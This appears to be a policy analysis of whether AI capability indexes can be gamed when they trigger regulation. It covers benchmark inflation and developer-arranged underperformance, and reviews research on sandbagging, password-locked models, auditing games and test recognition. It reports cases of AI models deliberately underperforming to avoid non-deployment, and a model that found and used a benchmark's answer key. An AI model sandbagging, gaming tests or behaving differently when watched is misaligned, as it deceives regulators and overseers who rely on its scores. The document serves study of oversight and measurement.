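Ho and colleagues also used their method to look for inflated scores. They compared benchmarks on which major developers had publicly reported scores with benchmarks on which none had, reasoning that developers optimise for the tests they advertise. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised set, equivalent to about 3 points on the ECI scale. The difference wasn't statistically significant, since random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps that large fairly often (average p-value 0.22). But the groups had only 9 and 10 benchmarks, too few to rule out moderate inflation. Also, no law at the time gave anyone a reason to suppress scores.

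### Anthropic's version

Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group, says Anthropic copied Epoch's code and then developed it separately. AECI differs mainly in its data. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have taken both the internal and the public tests, so the two sets are only weakly linked, and AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

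With AECI, the developer chooses the benchmarks, runs many of the tests, calculates the result and decides how much to publish. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, uses values read off a graph because Anthropic hadn't released them as numbers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic picked tests to move its score, and a company following its own progress has good reason to use its own tests. A regulator would need much more access before attaching legal duties to the result.

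In the system card, Anthropic used AECI to check whether its progress was speeding up by comparing the trend before and after a chosen earlier model. The later trend was between 1.9 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which model was chosen. A law that took effect when the speed of progress doubled could therefore apply or not depending on the company's choice of model. The summary also lists two limitations: the index is sensitive to which benchmarks are selected, and there are too few tests hard enough for the newest model.

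### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index was a composite score that mattered to the governments it covered. Its annual report ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company. Governments used their rank to attract investors, and the Bank drew on the report in 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion.

*Doing Business*, an outside review for the Bank (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), describes how staff calculated the index. They scored 41 items from 0 to 100, averaged these into 10 indicators, and averaged the indicators into a total, so each indicator made up a tenth of the total. The indicator for paying taxes had four parts, each worth 2.5 percent of the total, whether a government could change it with a new online form or only by rewriting its tax code.

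The cost-per-weight rule predicts that governments would start with the online form. Alfaro and colleagues mention reports that some countries did pursue easy points, adjusting small technicalities that could shift their position. Ranking made this more rewarding because many countries had similar scores, so a small gain could move one past several others.

India made the index a national project. In a brochure, the government's Press Information Bureau credits "intense engagement with the World Bank to better understand the methodology" with helping to shape India's strategy. Prime Minister Narendra Modi aimed for a place in the top 50, and according to the bureau, he told investors in 2019 that India had improved on 6 of the 10 indicators in the past year. India's rank rose from 142 in the report published in 2014 to 63 in the one published in 2019.

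Construction permits were one of the targets. Brookings' *How one country responded to disappointing Doing Business scores* describes how Delhi's municipal government acted on recommendations drawn from local feedback, and how Mumbai made a similar effort. In the 2016 report, India ranked 183rd for construction permits, and getting one took 191 days. Two years later it took 144 days, but India had risen only three places. By the last edition it had risen to 27th, according to BOOM's *How India Jumped 14 Places In World Bank's Ease Of Doing Business*.

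Delhi and Mumbai mattered so much because they were the only Indian cities the index covered. IFC (2014), the Bank's private-sector arm, announced that it had added a second city for the 11 economies with more than 100 million people. Before that, the index had used one city per country. FactChecker's *India Jumps 30 Places In Ease Of Doing Business* warned in 2017 that the new rank might not represent the rest of India. Reforming permits in two cities is much cheaper than reforming them across a country of more than a billion people, and it improved India's score just as much.

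A little of the rise came from the Bank's restatement of India's earlier rank of 142. On a comparable basis, the move to 130 was a gain of only four places, according to Firstpost's *How NDA govt pushed India up to 130* (2015). The economist Sanjay Reddy called it an exaggeration to credit the overall improvement to significant policy reform.

Still, most of what India did doesn't neatly fit the definition of gaming, since a builder in Delhi who waits 47 fewer days for a permit is better off. But a rise in rank couldn't show whether businesses elsewhere had gained anything. The index relied on experts' estimates of how long a procedure would take an imaginary company that followed every rule, and actual experience could be very different. Alfaro and colleagues cite a study that found a nearly zero correlation across countries between the experts' answers on starting a business and what real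 companies reported.

*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, found that in several countries the agencies set up to improve their country's Doing Business score later took on broader reforms that the indicators didn't capture. The evaluators still advised the Bank against using such global indicators as explicit reform targets in its projects.

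### Pressure on the people who keep score

The scandal that ended Doing Business had a different cause. In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the Bank paused the next report. That December, the World Bank (2020) published corrections for four countries. An internal audit found that managers had pressed staff to alter data. Nine of the 15 team members told the auditors they had been pressured, and eight of those had complied.

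In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the World Bank, reconstructed what happened to China's Doing Business score. In October 2017, China was about to fall from 78th to 85th place while the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. Senior staff looked for ways to prevent the fall. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but management rejected that for political reasons. Using only the better of China's two cities would also have raised the scores of competing countries, since the same change would have applied to them.

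Team leaders then searched for data points they could plausibly question with the "least damage" elsewhere in the report. They settled on three, one of which concerned a law on secured loans that existed only in China, so changing its score affected no other country. Together the three changes added nearly one point to China's total and put it back in 78th place. Here the scorers themselves were applying the cost-per-weight rule, and they mainly had to limit the risk of having to justify the change.

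Machen and colleagues attributed the pressure to senior aides of the Bank's president and to its chief executive at the time, Kristalina Georgieva. She strongly denied the findings, according to South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’*. The lawyers stressed they weren't accusing Chinese or other government officials of inappropriate conduct. They also found that staff working on the 2020 edition had raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it past Jordan on the list of top improvers, and had withheld credit for reforms in Azerbaijan on a manager's orders.

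On September 16, 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the report. The outside reviewers had already recommended dropping the total score and the rankings while still publishing the separate indicators. They argued that combining the indicators with arbitrary weights had invited the interference of recent years.

An index needs different defences against gaming by those it scores and pressure on those who do the scoring. Better weights or harder tests would not have protected the World Bank's Doing Business index, because the team's managers could change the data after the calculation. An AI index would face the same danger if the body running it answered to a minister who wanted to shield a national champion from regulation, or if it earned fees from the developers it scored. The World Bank had sold countries advice on improving their Doing Business results while it was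 grading them, which the reviewers called an apparent conflict of interest.

Some cases fall between the two. Bank staff told the reviewers they believed officials in several countries had instructed local experts how to answer the questionnaires. The governments were trying to improve their own scores, but did so by pressuring the people who supplied the data. This would have taken little effort where only one or two experts covered a topic, as was the case for about 14 percent of country and topic combinations.

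To guard against pressure on staff, the reviewers wanted the Bank to publish anonymised raw answers and its scoring code, so that outsiders could repeat the calculation and notice a late change. The same openness in an AI index would also help developers find the component that carries the most weight for the effort needed to change it.

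## How have developers raised the scores that make their reputation?

Public AI benchmarks show how developers treat scores when only sales and reputation are at stake. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies from the previous decade for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they wrote in their own name. The criticisms, which they sorted into nine groups, include contaminated data, misaligned incentives and gaming. Because they collected only papers that criticise benchmarks, their review doesn't measure how common each problem is. Studies of particular practices are more useful for that.

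### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. Each AI model i gets a strength π_i, and its chance of beating model j is π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the published scale, a model that leads another by 50 points should beat it about 57 percent of the time.

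*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and then published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, and Google had 10. Meta had 43 including those on Arena's separate image leaderboard. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

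Testing many variants raises the best score partly because some measurement errors are lucky. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in their paper gives an increase of about 100 points for only 10 variants. The two figures are inconsistent, so neither should carry much weight.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small live experiment in which its researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

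LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points through luck, and said this gain would fade as new votes came in. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This is true, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that margin.

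*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator, makes the stronger objection that the simulation mixed luck with legitimate gains. Variants of a model can differ in quality, and helping a developer find the best one is part of what a benchmark is for.

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true Arena scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best measured score will be about 36 points above the variants' average, of which about 25 points are real and 11 are luck. Fresh votes would remove only the 11 points. The other 25 are real in the sense that Arena's visitors do prefer the variant's answers, but a regulator might care about something else.

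Singh and colleagues also objected that private testing was unfair, calling it an unstated privilege of a few companies. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh's team disclosed in the paper that several of its members worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI.

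The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that an early reply from the operator didn't address the scores that companies withdrew without publishing. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawals and a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, includes neither, so developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw them. If a model has been through anonymous testing, its score now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. The new votes correct for a lucky score in testing, but outsiders still can't see how many attempts came before the published one.

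### Training on the test

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Contamination can happen without intent to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are published online.

GSM8k is a set of primary-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems like these, which they called GSM1k and kept private. A model that had learned arithmetic should do equally well on both sets if the new problems were no harder.

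Zhang and colleagues compared the new problems with the old ones in three ways. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Two AI models from before GSM8k's release also did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop. It seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation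 that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

Memorisation didn't fully explain the drops in score. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having memorised the text. Its developers had trained it with a reward model for mathematical reasoning, which may have passed on information about the right solutions. Another group of models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but hardly any drop. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by collecting similar problems or choosing the version that scores best.

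GSM8k is far too easy for current models, and attention has moved to programming. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent has to repair 500 real faults in public software projects, and the original repairs are also public. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models remembered the tasks by revealing each fault's description piece by piece and checking whether the models supplied details they hadn't yet been given. Each model showed clear signs of prior knowledge on more than 65 percent of the tasks. On more than 18 percent, it could recall parts of the actual repair or of the tests used to check it.

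They then disguised the projects by rewording the description, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting some passages without changing what the program does. A component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. An agent that understood the code should still be able to repair it, but scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

To check whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks created after the models' release. The success rate held up, although the agents needed more steps. This control makes their study more convincing than most. But the models were mainly smaller, cheaper ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so the drop may be different for the most capable models.

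*BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores. The ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8 percent of their scores. On that benchmark, scores fell by more than 20 percent on tasks rated at one to four hours of work, but by less than 10 percent on those rated at under an hour. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder set whose entries used older models, the loss was as high as 55.9 percent.

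A warning index relies on its hardest questions to tell the most capable models apart. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) assumes that hard questions are less exposed to contamination because specialists write them and fewer copies circulate. That may be true of specially written exam questions, but it doesn't seem to be true of programming tasks from public projects, where a difficult repair is as easy to download as a simple one.

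Benchmark designers have started to fix flawed tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier test, because the marking could be wrong and agents could get around the checks. The new version stops an agent from looking up the answer during the test, but the model may still have memorised it in training. Flawed tests can also make scores too low. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed on SWE-bench Verified and blamed 59.4 percent of the failures on the tests.

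### Appealing to the graders

When people or AI models do the grading, a developer can raise a score by learning what the graders like. To measure how much this can raise scores, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of data from Arena contests but the same total amount of training. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from Arena users in which an AI judge compares the answers with another model's.

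| Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the live ones, but a match found among ordinary models might not hold for a model trained to do well on the test.

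Arena data may help developers raise their scores because users' requests repeat. About 7 percent of the requests that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024 came up again word for word the next month. Testing many private variants can improve a developer's next model as well as inflate the current one's score, because each variant brings in more of this data.

### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That score was second on the leaderboard, but the Maverick that people could download was a different version.

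LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. The standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

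The drop of 30 places is less dramatic than it sounds because many models had similar scores. The leaderboard also had oddities, such as ranking some older models above widely used ones from Anthropic. The experimental version came fifth under LMArena's setting that adjusts for length and formatting, so the adjustment removed only part of its advantage. The customisation may have changed more than length and formatting, or the setting may not correct for them very well.

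A composite index would have ranked Maverick lower. On the ECI, it placed 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Combining many tests makes it harder for a high score on one to dominate the result, as long as all the scores come from the same model.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported the interview. LeCun was on bad terms with Meta by then, but his admission fits what the company had disclosed about the experimental version of the model. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had firmly denied that the company trained on test sets, but that was a separate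 accusation, so he and LeCun could both be right.

Using different variants for different tests can mislead badly even when each result is accurate. Suppose one variant scores 80 in programming and 60 in conversation, and another scores 65 and 78. Their averages are 70 and 71.5. A developer who reports the better result on each test can advertise 80 and 78, an average of 79, even though neither variant achieved both scores.

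### Choosing what to report

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention and under what conditions to run them. Omitting a benchmark is often innocent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, which AI companies have largely stopped reporting. Its results were no longer very informative. Leading models had been scoring between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and an honest score can't go much above 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

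Dropping a contaminated benchmark may be the responsible choice. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of concerns about contamination, while Anthropic's headline result left out tasks its model seemed to have memorised. But a company that drops a test because its model did badly can give the same reason, and outsiders can't easily check whether it's true.

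The choice of settings can matter just as much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis originally marked multiple-choice answers as wrong if a model wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. When it made the reasonable correction of accepting such answers, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's composite index without any change to the model itself. Maverick rose only from 49 to 50.

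Developers can also use more computation on each question. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Such a run demonstrates a real ability, but most customers will never pay for it.

It is hard to say how much selective reporting generally inflates scores, because the evidence is mostly unpublished results. Ho and colleagues compared advertised and unadvertised benchmarks, but their comparison was too small to settle the question.

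### Does training for a test make a model better?

Much of what developers do to raise a score also improves the model. Training a model on thousands of software repairs, for example, will probably make it better at programming. LMArena has made the stronger claim that any sizeable boost in an Arena score has to come from substantial improvements in the model.

A model with an inflated score can still have real ability. The score of Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell 6 percent on the new arithmetic problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. It is therefore useful to ask how much of a gain is real.

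Esposito and Zhang offer a simple way to think about it. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic error from causes such as contamination or training aimed at the test, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark, meaning how well its questions separate the models of the day. Fresh votes and repeated tests reduce the noise. They do nothing about ξ, so a very precise score can still be wrong in the same direction every time.

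Estimating ξ requires a second test that the developer couldn't have prepared for. Suppose a model's predecessor scored 60 on both a public benchmark and a new set of equally difficult questions, and the new model scores 80 on the public benchmark and 72 on the new set. Of the 20-point gain on the public benchmark, 12 points are real improvement in that skill and 8 are inflation. GSM1k worked roughly like this, though it compared the two tests for each model instead of following one model over time. The method depends on the new questions being equally hard, which is why Zhang and colleagues put so much effort into checking that they were.

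Disguising old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it needs a control like the one Chen and colleagues used. Without it, a drop in score could mean either that the model had memorised the original questions or that the disguise confused it.

A test of a different skill is weaker evidence of whether a score was gamed. The flat MMLU results in the Arena experiment show that the gain didn't spread to general knowledge, but nobody would expect training a model to answer Arena users to teach it history. The model may have become better at what those users want, which is useful to a chatbot company. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the score is meant to measure. If an index uses the Arena score to measure general capability, a gain in popularity alone inflates the index. Regularly comparing results on paired tests could also help detect inflated scores.

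### From reputation to law

In these cases, developers chose among model variants, built a special version for one leaderboard and picked which results to report, even though only their reputation depended on the scores. They would probably put at least as much effort into a score that could delay a release.

How often developers would cheat is much harder to predict. A company could face fines or prosecution for misleading a regulator, rather than the embarrassment it risks by exaggerating in a product announcement. Most of the practices described here also broke no clear rule at the time, and some developers would surely comply if a law forbade them. But outsiders caught the Llama 4 discrepancy within days because anyone could download the standard model. They couldn't have checked a model that Meta kept for internal use.

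The prediction applies most directly to an index of bad behaviour, such as Gray Swan's cheating rate, because developers could use their existing methods to look safe. On a capability index that triggers regulation, some developers would need to lower their scores instead. Not all the methods work in reverse, but a developer could still choose the lowest-scoring of several variants. In the earlier example, the worst of 27 variants would score about 36 points below the average, just as the best would score about 36 points above it.

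Memorised answers only push scores up, so contamination could make a capability index trigger regulation by overstating what a model can do. Developers would then have a legitimate reason to ask for corrections, but also an opportunity to avoid regulation. Suppose a model scores 80 on a programming test and the legal trigger is 75. If removing contaminated tasks lowers the score by 11.8 percent, the largest drop that *BenchChecker* found on SWE-bench Verified, the model ends up at about 70.6 and the law no longer applies. Whoever decides which tasks the model has memorised therefore also decides whether it needs a safety review. Anthropic itself decided which tasks counted as memorised for its headline results, which is sensible for a product announcement, but letting developers do so would be a serious weakness in a law.

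None of these studies found a developer deliberately lowering a score. Eriksson and colleagues mention research showing that developers can program models to underperform on tests, known as sandbagging, but that research does not show that any company has done this.

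## Can a developer keep a capable model's score below a trigger?

A developer could probably keep a capable model's score below a trigger, at least for a while, if the regulator relies on the developer's own tests or only reads the model's answers. This becomes much harder if an auditor can train a copy of the model. The evidence for both claims comes from laboratory studies, and there is no public evidence that any developer has suppressed a score to avoid a legal duty.

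### Forms of suppression

Weak elicitation is the simplest way to keep a score low. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving each task in a test. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 40, while one who allows five independent attempts and accepts any success will report about 92. Both scores are accurate. A developer could choose the weaker set-up to stay below a trigger, but a small or hurried testing team could also use it by accident, so the low score is weak evidence of intent.

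A developer could also deliberately escape a duty by submitting a less capable version of its model, such as an early one or one with restrictions that its own staff don't face. But companies also restrict public models for good reasons, and this can have the same effect on outside scores. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has safeguards that intercept prompts they flag as risky. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps sent those prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a log instead of in the answer. Most evaluators connected to the model directly and got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or retry on the older model. Either choice could make Fable 5 look less capable than it was.

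According to the wiki jc-aiwiki, another safeguard limited the model's ability on tasks related to developing frontier AI without telling the user. It reportedly affected only about 0.03 percent of traffic, but a test of AI research skills would consist almost entirely of such tasks. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this limit as the initial version of those safeguards. It was meant to prevent misuse, but an outside evaluator who didn't know about it could have badly underestimated the model.

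Delay leaves the regulator with an accurate score for an outdated model. If a developer's best model improves by one point a month, a six-month-old result is six points too low. A developer could stall on purpose, but a backlog at the testing body would have the same effect.

The remaining form is sandbagging, which a developer can arrange or a model can choose. Training a model to fail tests takes intent, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that careless training could produce similar behaviour. A developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only teach the model not to show it. If the model itself chose to sandbag, the developer would not have intended the low score, but would still benefit from it and have little reason to investigate.

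### What auditors have managed to detect

In laboratory studies, a little extra training has usually brought out a model's hidden abilities. Auditors have had much less success identifying which models had them.

The early studies mainly established that sandbagging was possible. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models of the time to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models complied. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, points out that the prompt told the model to give wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that a developer could arrange a low score, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would underperform without being told to.

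*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a study in which the model had a reason to underperform but was not told to. In the prompt, researchers gave the model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that condition, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

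Sandbagging is fairly easy to catch when a model writes down its plan. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 cases of sandbagging by GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, both now old. In nearly all of them, the written reasoning revealed the decision, and replacing that reasoning with an ordinary version restored the correct answer. If a model has learned to underperform by habit, its written reasoning may not show it.

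The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, led a harder exercise. Taylor and colleagues split into two teams. One prepared five models, and the other had to work out which were sandbagging. The first team had trained two of the models to do worse on some tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were normal, though some had harmless quirks meant to confuse the second team.

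| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only Oak correctly and concluded that Cedar was the one model fit to deploy. They suspected Yew because it performed worse than they expected, but it was a copy of a small model they already had for comparison, padded to look larger. In phase two, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They then got Cedar and Maple right but switched to the wrong answer on Oak, so they finished with two out of five correct. Coin flips would have averaged two and a half.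 The rules rewarded confident accusations, so the investigators may have exaggerated their probabilities, but they still misclassified three models.

Some of the individual methods did better than the team. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, picked up signs of deception in Cedar on many tests. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, partly because they also reacted to double negatives in other models. Random noise can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform, so after the game Taylor and colleagues added it to the two sandbagging models. The best scores with noise were on average 9.4 percent higher on tests where the models were sandbagging and 3.8 percent higher where they weren't, a difference too small to justify an accusation.

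Other studies have had more success, probably because their models were easier to catch. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), an AI monitor that saw only final answers reliably distinguished models trained to underperform from models that were simply weaker. Jang and colleagues call this encouraging but expected, since their models reasoned explicitly about underperforming. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit at Anthropic identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two normal ones. The three saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide it, and the audit wasn't about test scores. The investigators at the UK institute also did well in a practice round with cruder models, catching one of two sandbaggers and wrongly accusing none of the three normal models.

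Asking a model directly whether it is sandbagging is easy, but the answers can be misleading. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to five ordinary models. Three gave correct denials on every question, but Llama-3.3-70B gave false confessions on 3 questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 6.

Another check, borrowed from neuropsychology, looks for scores below chance, which can expose patients who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and a guesser would get 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 attempts. Someone who scores 10 almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this check on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the check missed them. It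 would also be little use against a developer trying to stay under a trigger, because a model whose score drops from 72 to 64 is still far above chance.

Even a fairly good detection method can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 10 of 100 models are sandbagging, and a method catches 9 of them but also flags a fifth of the rest. It would flag 27 models, 18 of them wrongly. The UK exercise involved too few models to estimate real error rates, but a regulator would need a considerably more accurate method than the one in this example before accusing a company of cheating.

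### Why further training can bring out hidden ability

The password method comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when a password was present and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by training the models on examples of good answers.

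Training on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. A model can't learn to program from a single program, so a large improvement suggests it already had the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, even those hidden behind a different password.

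Taylor and colleagues got similar results. Training on one correct solution brought both sandbagging models up to at least their full performance on the relevant test. Oak gained about 35 percentage points on its hacking challenges, although the password had raised its score by only 13. The investigators had run out of time to try this during the game, so they missed Oak.

This training also improves some models that are not sandbagging. Baobab, one of the normal models, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 percent, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. An improvement after training can therefore mean that the model was sandbagging, that its developer had not brought out its full ability,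 or that the training taught it how to do well on that particular test.

A regulator may not need to distinguish between the first two explanations when applying a trigger. If the law is about what a model can do, a model that scores 60 as submitted and 72 after a standard round of training has shown an ability of 72, whether the developer was dishonest or careless. The regulator could give every model the same training, test each one on fresh questions and use that score, without having to prove intent. Taylor and colleagues similarly suggest that removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it.

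Such a rule would still miss some hidden ability:

- Training on the wrong task may achieve nothing. Oak hid its ability on one kind of test only, and examples from other tests didn't bring it out. An auditor has to suspect the right skill.
- Good examples may not exist. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method becomes unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.
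- Reinforcement learning, the obvious substitute when examples are scarce, can fail on its own because it rewards only what the model actually tries.
- The model may be able to tell training from real use.

But even weak examples can help restore much of a model's performance. Jang and colleagues restored a model's coding performance in about 100 training steps, using filtered solutions from a smaller model. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) used only weaker AI models to supervise a sandbagging one. They found that training on examples followed by reinforcement learning worked, while neither method worked reliably alone. The combination recovered 88 to 99 percent of full performance, according to The Decoder's news report on the study.

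When the model could tell training from deployment, it could answer well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. With the weakest supervisor, the share of performance recovered fell from 88 to 36 percent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 percent in science. In all these studies, researchers installed the sandbagging themselves, and Taylor and colleagues caution that real cases may be harder to undo. Auditors would also need permission to train the model, which they may not have.

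### When a model recognises the test

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 89 percent of the time, compared with about 76 percent for the weakest models and 50 percent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families they compared. But Li and colleagues asked the models to judge, so their results don't show that models consider whether they are being tested without being prompted, or that they act on it.

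There is some evidence that models notice they are being tested without being prompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study that looked for signs of test recognition inside a model. The study found them on about 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in fewer than 1 percent of real conversations. Recognizing a test can raise a score as well as lower it. In one incident the paper describes, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and used the answer key.

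Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as a model's result under test-like conditions minus its result in ordinary use. Suppose a model scores 60 on an official test and the trigger is 65. If it would score 72 in ordinary use, the differential is −12 and the official score is misleading. The model stays below the trigger in ordinary use only if the test lowers its score by less than 5 points. An average across both conditions can't reveal the differential, since a model that scores 100 in test-like conditions and 0 in ordinary use has the same average as one that scores 50 in both. The auditor has to measure the two conditions separately, but some dangerous tasks have no ordinary use to compare with.

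*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that a model may suspect a test simply because the task is unusual and the stakes are high. In that case, the model would have the same suspicion if it met the task in real use, so its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide.

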